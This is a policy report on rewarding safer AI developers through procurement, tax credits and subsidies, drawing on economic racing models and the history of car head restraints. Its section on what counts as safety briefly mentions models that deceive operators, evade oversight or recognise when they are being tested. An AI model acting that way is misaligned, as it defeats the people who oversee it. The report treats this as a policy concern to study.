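# Should governments reward safety-focused AI developers through procurement or subsidies?

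## What would it mean to reward a safer AI developer?

Governments can reward AI developers that take more care over safety in two ways. They can buy from them through procurement, the process by which a public body chooses suppliers and buys goods or services. They can also offer a safety subsidy, which is public money, including tax relief, that pays part of the cost of safety work or goes to customers who buy safer systems. A developer that ignores either offer breaks no law and loses only the reward.

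The idea of using government purchasing to reward safer AI developers predates today's leading models. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* (Sarkesian and Doty, 2021, in Issues in Science and Technology) urged the US government to tighten its buying standards after controversies over inaccurate facial recognition and biased crime-risk scores. The federal government spends nearly $700 billion a year on outside contractors, according to *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024). AI has been a small part of that. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) put federal contracts with companies whose services rely on AI at just over $2 billion in fiscal year 2022.

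### What frontier developers sell

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce software and answer expert questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the best known. They mostly sell access to their models. Anthropic sells access to Claude in three ways, according to *Meet the Father of Claude* (InterCapital): programmers and firms pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes, large customers sign fixed-rate contracts for reserved capacity, and individuals subscribe from $20 a month. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A reward has to be large or well targeted for a company of that size to notice it.

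An agency that buys access to a model does not hold the model, so the seller can change it after the agency has signed. The seller would also rather not maintain a different version for every customer. Polsky and Doty make this point about cities and states, and conclude that the standards California's public bodies set could become national ones in practice. The argument is weaker for an agency large enough to order its own version.

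Where frontier AI begins is a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) defines it by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes rules for developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A binding rule gives companies near such a threshold a reason to stay below it, whereas a reward gives them a reason to claim they are above it.

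### What counts as safety

"Safety" covers four different things here, and a developer can be good at one and poor at another.

Reliability is the kind of safety that affects a buyer directly. Models invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice, and an agency that uses them bears the consequences. Protection against misuse is meant to stop people from using a model to do harm, for instance to write malicious software or help make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

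Model security means keeping thieves and unauthorised users away from the model. In a letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that a serious incident can happen whether or not a developer has released the model, citing the unauthorised users who gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Controlling the system's own harmful behaviour means preventing harm that nobody wants but that the model causes by deceiving its operators or evading oversight. Testing for this behaviour is difficult because models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

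Ordinary buyers already have a reason to pay for reliability, so the case for a special reward rests mostly on misuse, security and control, where much of the damage would fall on people who aren't customers.

Proposals differ on what counts as safety. In *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation listed eight fields of research that would earn tax relief, including data privacy, bias, and collaboration between humans and AI. The group's 2026 blueprint names five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. A developer could earn the 2025 credit for privacy research without addressing any of these five risks. Much of the older writing on procurement is chiefly concerned with bias, privacy and transparency in public services.

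### Product, practice or company

A government that wants to reward safety also has to decide what the reward attaches to.

A government can reward a safer product. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel proposes a tax credit for customers who subscribe to AI services that hold a safety certificate, and suggests 10% of the price as an illustration. This has the advantage of rewarding the services people use, wherever their developers are headquartered. But a certificate describes a model on the day of the test, and developers update their models often. A product reward also misses whatever developers do not sell, including models they use internally before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its rules to cover internal use because a model can reach a dangerous level of capability there first.

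A government can instead reward safer practices, such as testing before release, publishing the results, employing safety staff, and writing down in advance which findings would make the developer stop. Practices leave records, so an auditor can check them without determining how dangerous a model is. But a developer can carry them out superficially. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that OpenAI staff reportedly rushed safety evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024 to launch ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for harmful persuasion. OpenAI would still have qualified for a reward that only required it to run an evaluation.

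Rewarding the company as a whole is the most ambitious option. Arbel's "AI Safety Charter" would give firms that lead on safety priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, lighter paperwork and access to government data. In its letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a system's abilities depend on the software and computing power around the model as well as on the model. This is one argument for judging companies, since a definition that fits one model may go out of date quickly, while the developer remains. The drawback is that judging a company requires discretion, because there is no formula for deciding whether a firm with excellent security and careless testing is "safer" than a firm with the opposite record.

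The three can diverge, so evidence about one is weak evidence about another. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks in its blueprint for two kinds of checks on each developer. Testing the model can reveal a dangerous capability that the developer never responded to, and inspecting the developer's conduct can reveal that it never ran such tests.

### The instruments

The table sets out nine instruments in their usual form. Designs vary, and a government can combine them.

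| Instrument | What the developer gains | Who pays | Who decides | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility condition | The right to compete for a contract at all | The developer, to qualify; the agency, if fewer bidders mean higher prices | Lawmakers or a central office set the condition; the agency applies it | Whether the supplier meets a fixed minimum |
| Evaluation preference | Extra points or a price advantage for its bid | The agency, when it accepts a dearer or less capable bid | The agency's evaluators | How much safer one bid is than another |
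| Contract terms | A sale, with safety duties attached | The agency, through the price; the developer, for costs the price leaves out | The agency and the supplier, in negotiation | Whether the supplier keeps its promises during the contract |
| Tax credit | A lower tax bill, or customers with one | Taxpayers, through lost revenue | Lawmakers write the rules; the tax authority judges claims | Spending that qualifies, or a product's certificate |
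| Grant | Money for a named project, usually up front | Taxpayers, through an agency's budget | Officials and expert reviewers | The promise of the proposal, then the work delivered |
| Prize | Money after a success | Taxpayers or a donor | Judges | Whether an entry meets the published target |
| Purchase guarantee | A certain customer for a product that does not exist yet | Taxpayers, if the product arrives | The agency that writes the specification | Whether the finished product meets the specification |
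| Subsidised computing | Cheap or free machine time | Taxpayers, or a cloud company that donates capacity | A committee that allocates the time | Whether the recipient used the time for safety work |
| Public recognition | A medal, a label or a place in a ranking | The awarding body, for the cost of assessment | The awarding body or its panel | Achievement compared with other developers |

Several of these have been proposed in concrete form. In the letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for an eligibility condition that would limit federal contracts to developers that have completed a government-designed evaluation and received clearance to release. For contract terms, *AI's Procurement Challenge* (2023), from NAIAC, a US federal advisory committee on AI, suggests that the agency and vendor agree to evaluate the system jointly, so that the agency can set its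 goals once work is under way and need not accept the methods in the vendor's original bid. In testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, Whittaker asked lawmakers to make the National AI Research Resource permanent to widen access to data and computing power. A safety version would reserve part of such a resource for safety research. For recognition, Arbel wants a presidential medal modelled on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which carries no cash.

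The instruments differ most in the last column of the table. Spending is the easiest to count, but it is also the furthest from what the government wants, since money can go into poor research. Prizes and purchase guarantees avoid that problem by paying for results, but someone must be able to describe the result beforehand, which is hard for AI. Arbel concedes that nobody yet has the equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a specific device a government could name and order.

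Independent verifiers, outside bodies that check a developer's safety claims and report or certify the results, could do some of the measuring for officials. Americans for Responsible Innovation judges that no healthy market for such verifiers exists today and proposes that government examiners start the work.

### Externality, additionality and capture

Much of the disagreement about rewards comes down to three ideas from economics and political science.

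An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price doesn't reflect it. If a company sells an image generator and a customer uses it to make fake sexual pictures of a neighbour, the neighbour is harmed despite having no part in the sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar example. Benefits can spill over too. When one developer publishes a good safety technique, its rivals can use it for free. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, bases the case for a tax credit on this spillover.

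Additionality is the share of rewarded activity that would not have happened without the reward. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $40 million on safety research next year, and the government offers a 25% credit on all such spending. If the developer spends $40 million as planned, the treasury loses $10 million and the public gets no new research. If the credit leads the developer to spend $50 million, the treasury loses $12.5 million and the public gets $10 million of additional research. It would be cheaper for the developer to keep its original plans and relabel $10 million of ordinary product testing as safety research, which would look the same on a tax return as a real $10 million increase.

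Regulatory capture happens when a policy comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. A government that wants to define "safe" will ask people who understand the technology, and many of them work for the largest developers. If those experts sincerely recommended that every qualifying company keep a safety department of 200 people, because their own employers have one, a small rival with a safer model but no such department would get nothing. The risk is practical, since the White House reportedly planned to rely on experts from leading firms for its review of new models. In its May 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed that plan but asked the White House to add independent researchers and academics.

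Favouritism is a separate failing, in which an official ignores the stated criteria and chooses winners for political or personal reasons. One safeguard, proposed in the same letter, is for reviewers to step aside when their part of government is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had made such conflicts a practical concern.

### Who holds which view

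Arbel is the most prominent advocate of rewards, arguing that they suit a deregulatory Washington and can prepare the way for firmer rules. *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes giving rewards through the tax code and taking tax benefits back from developers that prove unsafe. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, supports rules as much as rewards. It backs a research credit and contract conditions. In its 2026 blueprint, it also asks Congress for binding standards with penalties.

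Others put binding rules first. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models before release, and the think tank thinks today's voluntary review will not last. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is sceptical of AI regulation in general but makes an exception for targeted rules on catastrophic risk.

A third camp distrusts official judgment of AI models. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) expects mandatory government review to add little security while damaging innovation and competition. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) also objects to a larger federal role. Both wrote against vetting, not rewards, and part of their objection is weaker against rewards because a developer can turn one down. The rest still applies, because an official who gives one company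 an advantage for being safer has to make much the same judgment as one who approves a model for release.

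## Why might the market supply too little safety, and when would a reward help?

How much officials need to make that judgment depends on how much safety customers already pay for, because rewarding precautions that already sell adds no safety.

### The safety that customers will pay for

A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes has reason to pay more for one that doesn't invent doses or leak records, but almost no reason to pay for safeguards against misuse by strangers.

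*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how customers' demand for safety affects an AI developer. One developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers and the developer loses nothing directly. The developer still has a reason to improve the model, because agencies will pay a higher fee for one that causes fewer accidents. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/Eᵝ, where E is the effective amount of safety training in the version the firm uses, b is the accident cost that more training could remove, β is how quickly training removes it, and a is the rest of the cost. Because the developer and each firm bargain over the fee, the developer collects only part of what its safety work is worth to customers and may do too little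 of it.

In Tsoy's model, whether a safety subsidy increases total safety can depend on whether it goes to the AI developer or to the firms downstream. If those firms already do some safety training of their own, subsidising the developer makes it train more, but the firms cut back enough to leave total safety unchanged, unless the subsidy is so large that they stop training altogether. Subsidising the firms does raise the total. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risk.

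Developers say that safety attracts customers. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. A manager at the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered the model more secure. But when Anthropic's head of business in the Americas explained the preference, she talked about the kind of reliability buyers would want from any software, such as whether the model makes things up and whether it does what the customer asked.

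Kahn concludes that Anthropic won business customers largely because its models did the work better, especially in programming. The design company Figma chose Claude for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it for spreadsheets and presentations. Customers also considered price. Rival models were considerably cheaper, and an IBM executive said a product built only on Claude would probably have cost too much.

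Market shares don't show why buyers chose a model. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, found that 44% were using Anthropic's models in production, while OpenAI still took about 56% of spending. A preference for safety and a preference for good code would explain Anthropic's rise equally well. To tell which mattered, someone would have to offer buyers equally capable models that differ only in their safeguards.

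Private customers do pay for some of the safety that benefits strangers. Many of Anthropic's customers think its safeguards are harder to get around, according to Kahn, and the same safeguards that stop a company's chatbot from producing hate speech or revealing secrets can stop it from explaining how to make a biological weapon. A bank that buys these safeguards to protect itself therefore also helps protect the public, but it has no reason to pay for more than its own reputation requires.

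Demand for safety also varies by customer. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes four markets. Businesses and governments tend to be cautious buyers. Consumers often cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and part of the risk they take falls on others. The fourth market is the developer's own use of its models, which has no outside customer to demand safety. CNAS wants governments to signal through their purchases that they will pay for safety and security.

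Even a developer that sells on its safety record faces pressure to compromise on safety. In February 2026, Amodei acknowledged that balancing safety with commercial pressure is difficult, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). The underlying problem, according to *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024) from the German economic research institute ZEW, is that developers capture much of the value of a more capable model but bear only a fraction of what a safety failure could cost. Rivalry makes this worse, as a small example shows.

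### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers can each adopt a safety measure that costs 10 and returns 7 to the developer through fewer complaints and a better reputation. Each developer that adopts it also cuts the expected harm to the public by 40. If only one adopts the measure, the other releases its model sooner and takes business worth 15 from its rival.

In each cell below, the first number is the developer's result and the second is its rival's.

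| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer adopts** | −3, −3 | −18, +15 |
| **Developer skips** | +15, −18 | 0, 0 |

If the rival adopts, the developer gets −3 by adopting and +15 by skipping. If the rival skips, it gets −18 by adopting and 0 by skipping. Skipping is better by 18 in both cases, so both developers skip. The public misses out on a harm reduction of 80 that would have cost the industry 6.

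A reward has to cover the whole gap of 18. The measure's net cost accounts for 3, which is all a developer without rivals would need. The other 15 is the business at stake. A rule that binds both developers costs each only 3, because neither can take customers from the other by skipping the measure.

The table below compares the policies, ignoring the cost of enforcement. A rival is "out of reach" if neither the reward nor the rule applies to it, for example because it is abroad.

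| Policy | Developer | Rival | Treasury pays | Public harm falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of 18 each | +15 | +15 | 36 | 80 |
| Rule that binds both | −3 | −3 | 0 | 80 |
| Reward of 18, rival out of reach | 0 | +15 | 18 | 40 |
| Rule, rival out of reach | −18 | +15 | 0 | 40 |

The reward is still worth paying, since it costs 36 and reduces harm by 80. But it leaves each developer 15 better off than before, because it compensates them for business they don't lose once both adopt. A government that required both to adopt and reimbursed each developer's cost of 3 would spend 6 instead of 36.

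The rule costs developers little only if it covers every significant competitor. If it cannot bind the rival, it costs the remaining developer 18, the same amount a reward would have to pay. A government that cannot bind foreign competitors therefore has a better case for paying its own developers than it would if the rule bound both developers.

Whether developers would welcome the rule depends on how much the measure returns to them. At a return of 7, they are better off if both skip the measure, so they would lobby against the rule. If the measure returned 12, both would gain 2 by adopting it together, but each would still gain 15 by skipping it alone, so they would want a rule that bound them both.

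### How much of the pressure comes from rivalry

In the example, rivalry accounts for 15 of the 18. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) makes a similar split using a much more detailed model. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going more slowly leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all three.

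Gan asks how large a monthly cut in danger a developer would demand before it accepts one more month of delay. If a common rule slowed everyone together, the answer would be r, the monthly rate at which the developers discount future profits. For a developer in a race it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning it. The first term is Nr instead of r because each developer counts only its own share of the shared danger. The second term is the gain from beating rivals. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. A racing developer thus demands about 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the industry would if it moved together.

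In this calibration, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow part of the way and the chance falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved by the common rule. Gan doesn't model payments, but a reward that persuaded one developer to slow down would have the same limit.

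The direction of these results deserves more weight than their sizes. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability. The prize dominates the formula largely because of that choice. The split between the prize and the shared danger also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, and removing it second closes 39%. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the average of these two shares falls from 65% to 44%, and the shared danger matters more than the prize.

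Developers might slow down without government intervention. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms whose capabilities can run ahead of a slowly rising level of safety. They find an equilibrium in which the leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms all make this outcome easier to sustain. A subsidy that sped up safety research would therefore help, but it would not guarantee a pause, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

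### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Subsidised computing is one of the simplest rewards to give. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show how it can backfire. Each developer in their model buys computing power at price r and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, it produces

performance: p = B · X_p^β

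safety: s = A · X_s^α · p^−θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how much safety and performance improve with more computing power. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

The variable s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so the probability is s/(1 + s). In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the probability that none does. A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of the total performance. Its expected payoff is

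σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody wins and each developer loses d. The outcomes studied are Nash equilibria, in which no developer can do better by changing its own spending. These were found by computer, so the results are patterns across many tested values, not proofs.

When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a price cut leads every developer to double its spending on both performance and safety. The odds of safety then change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the factor is 0.84, so the odds get worse despite the extra spending on safety. If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.19 and the odds improve. A general discount on computing is therefore a good safety policy only if the extra safety work offsets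 the risk from the extra capability.

By contrast, a large enough discount for one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller discount can reduce safety by intensifying competition without ending it. The result for large discounts assumes that the developer cares about performance only as a means of winning. A developer that wanted powerful AI for its own sake might keep pursuing performance even after its rivals could no longer compete.

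Jensen and colleagues find that giving the discount to the more careful developer is right only under certain conditions, which depend on what "careful" means. If it means believing that safety is hard to achieve, subsidising the careful developer is better than subsidising its rival when the two developers' beliefs are far apart and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Subsidising the careful developer may not be better when their beliefs are closer or when any developer can cause a disaster.

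If "careful" means expecting more harm from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer. A discount for the careful developer makes its rival fall behind and cut corners, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the damage. Subsidising the rival instead eases the pressure on the developer most likely to cut corners, while the careful one is better able to keep its standards without help. This finding complicates the case for rewarding safer companies, but it applies to money the recipient can spend on performance as well as on safety.

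### Paying only for safety

Governments could instead attach conditions to the money. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu's summary of their follow-up work, compares three policies: a subsidy that developers can use only for safety research, a subsidy on all their spending if they meet a safety standard, and a penalty if they fail to meet it. All three generally do better than an unrestricted computing subsidy. The two that depend on a standard can be much more effective than the safety-research subsidy, in both safety and cost.

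The standard in the second version applies to the safety a developer will reach after it receives the money. An auditor examines the developer's spending plans and certifies them only if they meet the target. This differs from paying a company for its good record, since a company that was careful before the subsidy could spend the money on going faster. Because any developer that meets the standard qualifies, the policy doesn't provoke rivals in the way that singling out one company can. According to the paper, developers may even prefer severe penalties if that is what it takes to stop their competitors from cutting corners. That holds in the worked example when the measure returns 12, but not when it returns 7.

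One reason that money tied to safety research does less well may be that developers use part of the benefit to move faster. Gan finds that when safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if developers kept to their old pace, but they speed up because the danger is lower. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Most of the benefit remains, but a government that ignored the speedup would overestimate how much safety its money had bought.

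A narrow reward can also pass information to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a developer that discovers a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning helps them prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the developer is making progress, which may lead the rival to invest sooner. A subsidy for warnings produces more of them, but it can also make each one more likely to prompt that response. The subsidy that minimises accidents is above zero only if the developer has little of its own to lose in an accident, and even then it has an upper limit.

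### Rewards against penalties

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with penalties. In its model, two developers race over many rounds. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost c and limit its speed to 1, or skips them, which costs nothing and gives it a faster speed s. The developers divide a small market benefit b in every round, in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize B. A developer that wins without precautions loses everything with probability p_r. The paper then follows a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

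When the prize is large, the outcome depends on two conditions. The developers as a group do better with precautions if

(1 − p_r) · s < 1

that is, if the risk of losing everything outweighs the extra speed. But copying leads them to take precautions only if

3 · (1 − p_r) · s < 1

The 3 comes from adding up each strategy's share of the prize against both types of opponent. A reckless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one and half against another reckless one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A careful developer gets half against another careful one and nothing against a reckless one, so its total is a third as large. If reckless development is 1.5 times as fast, precautions are best for the group when p_r is above 0.33, but developers settle on them only when it is above 0.78. Between those values, developers race even though they would all be better off if none of them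 did.

The rewards in this model come from other developers. A careful developer helps another careful one to go faster by s_β, for example by sharing staff or knowledge, and slows itself by s_α in doing so. For a developer that gives such help, the second condition becomes

3 · (1 − p_r) · s < 1 + s_β − s_α

so the reward helps only if it adds more speed than it costs. With s_β at 3 and s_α at 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. The weakness is that a careful developer can accept help and give none. Those who give it do worse than those who don't, so they remain rare, although their presence does make precautions more common. A government that paid for rewards out of taxes would not have this problem.

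Penalties in the model slow reckless developers. They work even when they slow the punisher as much as the target, and between the two thresholds they usually reduce recklessness at least as well as rewards do. Rewards can do better when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient by much more. When the risk is low, however, effective penalties also suppress fast development that would have left the developers better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and find that rewards do not cause it. They recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and penalties once it is clearly high.

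That recommendation assumes that in a disaster the reckless developer loses its own winnings and nobody else is harmed. In the model, "better for the group" means better for the developers. If strangers also suffer, precautions become worthwhile at a lower risk than 0.33, and some of what the paper counts as over-regulation would be justified. The paper's case for rewards is strongest for failures that mainly hurt the company responsible, but a government has the least reason to pay to prevent those.

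Penalties may still work without this drawback. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later summary of this line of research, reports that punishing only where there is a voluntary commitment to precautions avoids over-regulation and still reduces recklessness substantially.

Rules can also backfire. Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the firms that adapt a general model to a particular use. A suitable standard for both those firms and the original developer can leave all of them better off, because each can count on the other to do its part. Tsoy models safety costs differently, includes competition among the firms, and finds no backfire, so the result seems to depend on how the supply chain works.

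### Subsidies that make a harmful industry larger

The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates identified another risk in *The Theory of Environmental Policy*, first published in 1975. A tax on each tonne of pollution and a subsidy for each tonne avoided give an existing factory the same reason to clean up, but the tax lowers its profits while the subsidy raises them. In a competitive industry, the higher profits from a subsidy attract new factories and keep open some that would have closed. The industry as a whole can then pollute more than it did without any policy, even though each factory is cleaner.

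Suppose ten firms each cause expected harm of 100, and a subsidy leads each to cut that to 80. Total expected harm falls from 1,000 to 800. But if the subsidy also attracts four more firms that each cause expected harm of 80, the total rises to 1,120, which is more than without the subsidy.

The reward in the worked example makes the business more profitable, leaving both developers 15 better off. A payment of 3 would cover the cost of the measure without adding to profits, but neither developer would accept it while skipping the measure could win 15. Unless it is combined with another policy, the reward therefore has to pay more than the measure costs.

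Training a frontier model is so expensive that a safety subsidy is unlikely to bring in many new companies. It could more plausibly keep a struggling developer going or help an established one expand. Even one extra competitor may matter. In Gan's model, going from three developers to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, because each has one more rival to beat. Jensen and colleagues' model cannot capture this effect because no developer can enter or leave the race.

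### The developer that says no

A developer can refuse a reward, and the one with the most to gain from skipping precautions is the most likely to refuse. Suppose one of the two developers in the worked example is better at winning customers and would gain 25, not 15, by skipping precautions while its rival adopts them. It would want a reward of at least 28 to adopt them too. If the government offers each developer 20, this developer can refuse and take 25 in business from its rival. The rival pays its net cost of 3, receives 20, loses 25 and ends up at −8. If the rival expects this, it will refuse as well.

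The government could offer 28 to everyone, which overpays the cautious developer, or make a larger offer only to the aggressive one, which rewards it for being aggressive. It could also tie the reward to something the aggressive developer values more than the business it would win, such as access to a large government market. A penalty avoids this problem if the government has the power to impose it, because the developer doesn't have to agree.

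### What the models leave out

All of these models simplify the problem of telling which developers are safe. Han and colleagues let developers see whether a competitor took precautions in the previous round. Jensen and colleagues assume that whoever sets the price of computing knows what each developer is like. Their follow-up relies on an auditor who can judge a spending plan. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. None of the models includes relabelling, which would make a restricted subsidy resemble an unrestricted one, the kind that performed worst.

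The racing models also largely leave out customers. In Gan's model, income from customers during the race doesn't affect developers' decisions, and in the model of Jensen and colleagues, only performance improves the odds of winning. Safety therefore doesn't attract customers in either model. Tsoy's model includes customers who value safety, but it has no race for a single prize and no catastrophe. If Anthropic is right that a reputation for safety brings in business, developers gain less from skipping precautions than the racing models imply. In the worked example, if the gain from skipping alone fell from 15 to 10, a reward of 13 would be enough.

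That gain is the figure a government would most need to set a reward, but none of the models measures it. Gan infers it from an assumed level of spending, and the others choose values to illustrate a mechanism. The gain probably also changes from month to month, since a developer a few weeks behind a rival's launch benefits more from cutting a test short than one with a comfortable lead.

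## How did head restraints and other car safety features become standard?

Arbel argues for rewarding AI developers by drawing on the long record of how car companies acted when safety cost money and customers could decline it. In 1959 Volvo let its rivals use its three-point seat belt for free, believing that drivers cared about safety, and it went on to become one of the world's best-known car brands. If safety features spread because buyers wanted them, and governments required them only afterwards, a modest reward might start the same process in AI.

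Head restraints, which limit neck injury in rear-end crashes, are a good test of that account because US records show roughly how many cars had them before the law required them.

### Head restraints before and after the mandate

When another car hits from behind, the seat pushes the driver's body forward while the head snaps back over the top of the seat. The resulting neck injury, whiplash, is common but seldom serious. During the 1960s, more than 400,000 Americans a year suffered it in rear-end crashes, according to *An Evaluation of Head Restraints* (Kahane, 1982), a review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Head restraints made the seat taller to stop the head from snapping back. Researchers at the University of California at Los Angeles were crash-testing prototypes by 1956, and some carmakers sold head restraints as an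 option from 1964.

Few cars had head restraints before the federal government required them. Kahane found them in 3% of cars from the 1967 model year, 12% from 1968 and 88% from 1969. The requirement, Standard 202, took effect on 1 January 1969, partway through the 1969 model year, so many manufacturers fitted head restraints a few months early. They had known the date since February 1968. The percentages are estimates of production based on a sample of cars that later crashed, but the error is not plausibly large enough for most 1968 cars to have had head restraints.

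| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | University researchers crash-test prototypes |
| 1964 | Some carmakers offer head restraints as an option |
| July 1966 | The government requires them in its own new cars from October 1967 |
| December 1966 | NHTSA proposes the same for all new cars |
| 1967 model year | 3% of cars have them |
| February 1968 | NHTSA issues the final rule |
| 1968 model year | 12% of cars have them |
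| January 1969 | Standard 202 takes effect |
| 1969 model year | 88% of cars have them |
| 1974 | NHTSA proposes taller restraints and later drops the plan |
| September 1991 | The standard extends to light trucks |
| September 2009 | A stricter standard fully replaces the original |

In 1967, three years after the first head restraints went on sale, 3% of cars had them. The share rose to 12% in 1968, before any national law applied, which could support the market account. But by the time the 1968 models went on sale, the government was about to require head restraints in its own cars and had proposed requiring them in all cars. Some of the 12% may reflect those plans, so the 1967 figure is a better measure of what customers wanted.

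Carmakers weren't pressing for them either. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) reports that before 1966 the industry thought safety hurt sales and that the public would not pay for it. Companies budgeted almost nothing for safety research. The industry later rated Standard 202 as having "questionable benefits", though that rating comes from an informal paper by one consultant, who had monitored safety standards for the carmakers' trade association.

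The market account fits some other safety features better than head restraints, which companies did not adopt before the law required them. Manufacturers installed door locks that met the later federal standard in 1965 models and stronger windshields in 1966 models, although neither standard took effect until 1968. Kahane notes that the industry did much of the research behind the early standards, and that many cars already met or exceeded them when they became law.

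### What buyers chose once they had to have one

Standard 202 required a seatback at least 27.5 inches high but left the design to the manufacturer. Some cars had fixed restraints, usually just a taller seat, and others had a separate pad that the occupant could raise or lower. Buyers of many models could choose between the two, so sales after 1969 give some idea of how much they valued the safer design.

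Fixed restraints were safer and cheaper than adjustable ones. Kahane compared injuries in Texas crashes and estimated that fixed restraints cut a driver's risk of injury in a rear impact by 17% (uncertainty range 9% to 25%), while adjustable ones cut it by 10% (4% to 17%). Adjustable restraints were less effective mainly because occupants left about 75% of them in the lowest position. Over the life of a car, including the fuel to carry their weight, a fixed pair cost $12 and an adjustable pair $40 in 1981 dollars.

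Even so, 72% of the cars sold between 1969 and 1981 had adjustable head restraints. Three-quarters of people who bought a 1981 Pontiac Grand Prix paid extra for seats that included them. Only 4% of those who bought that year's Pontiac LeMans chose optional seats with fixed restraints, even though those seats cost nothing extra. Manufacturers told NHTSA that customers found the tall seats confining and hard to see past. The sales figures don't isolate buyers' preferences about restraints, because adjustable ones often came with plusher seats. Buyers may have been choosing the upholstery, in which case neck protection was a small part of their decision.

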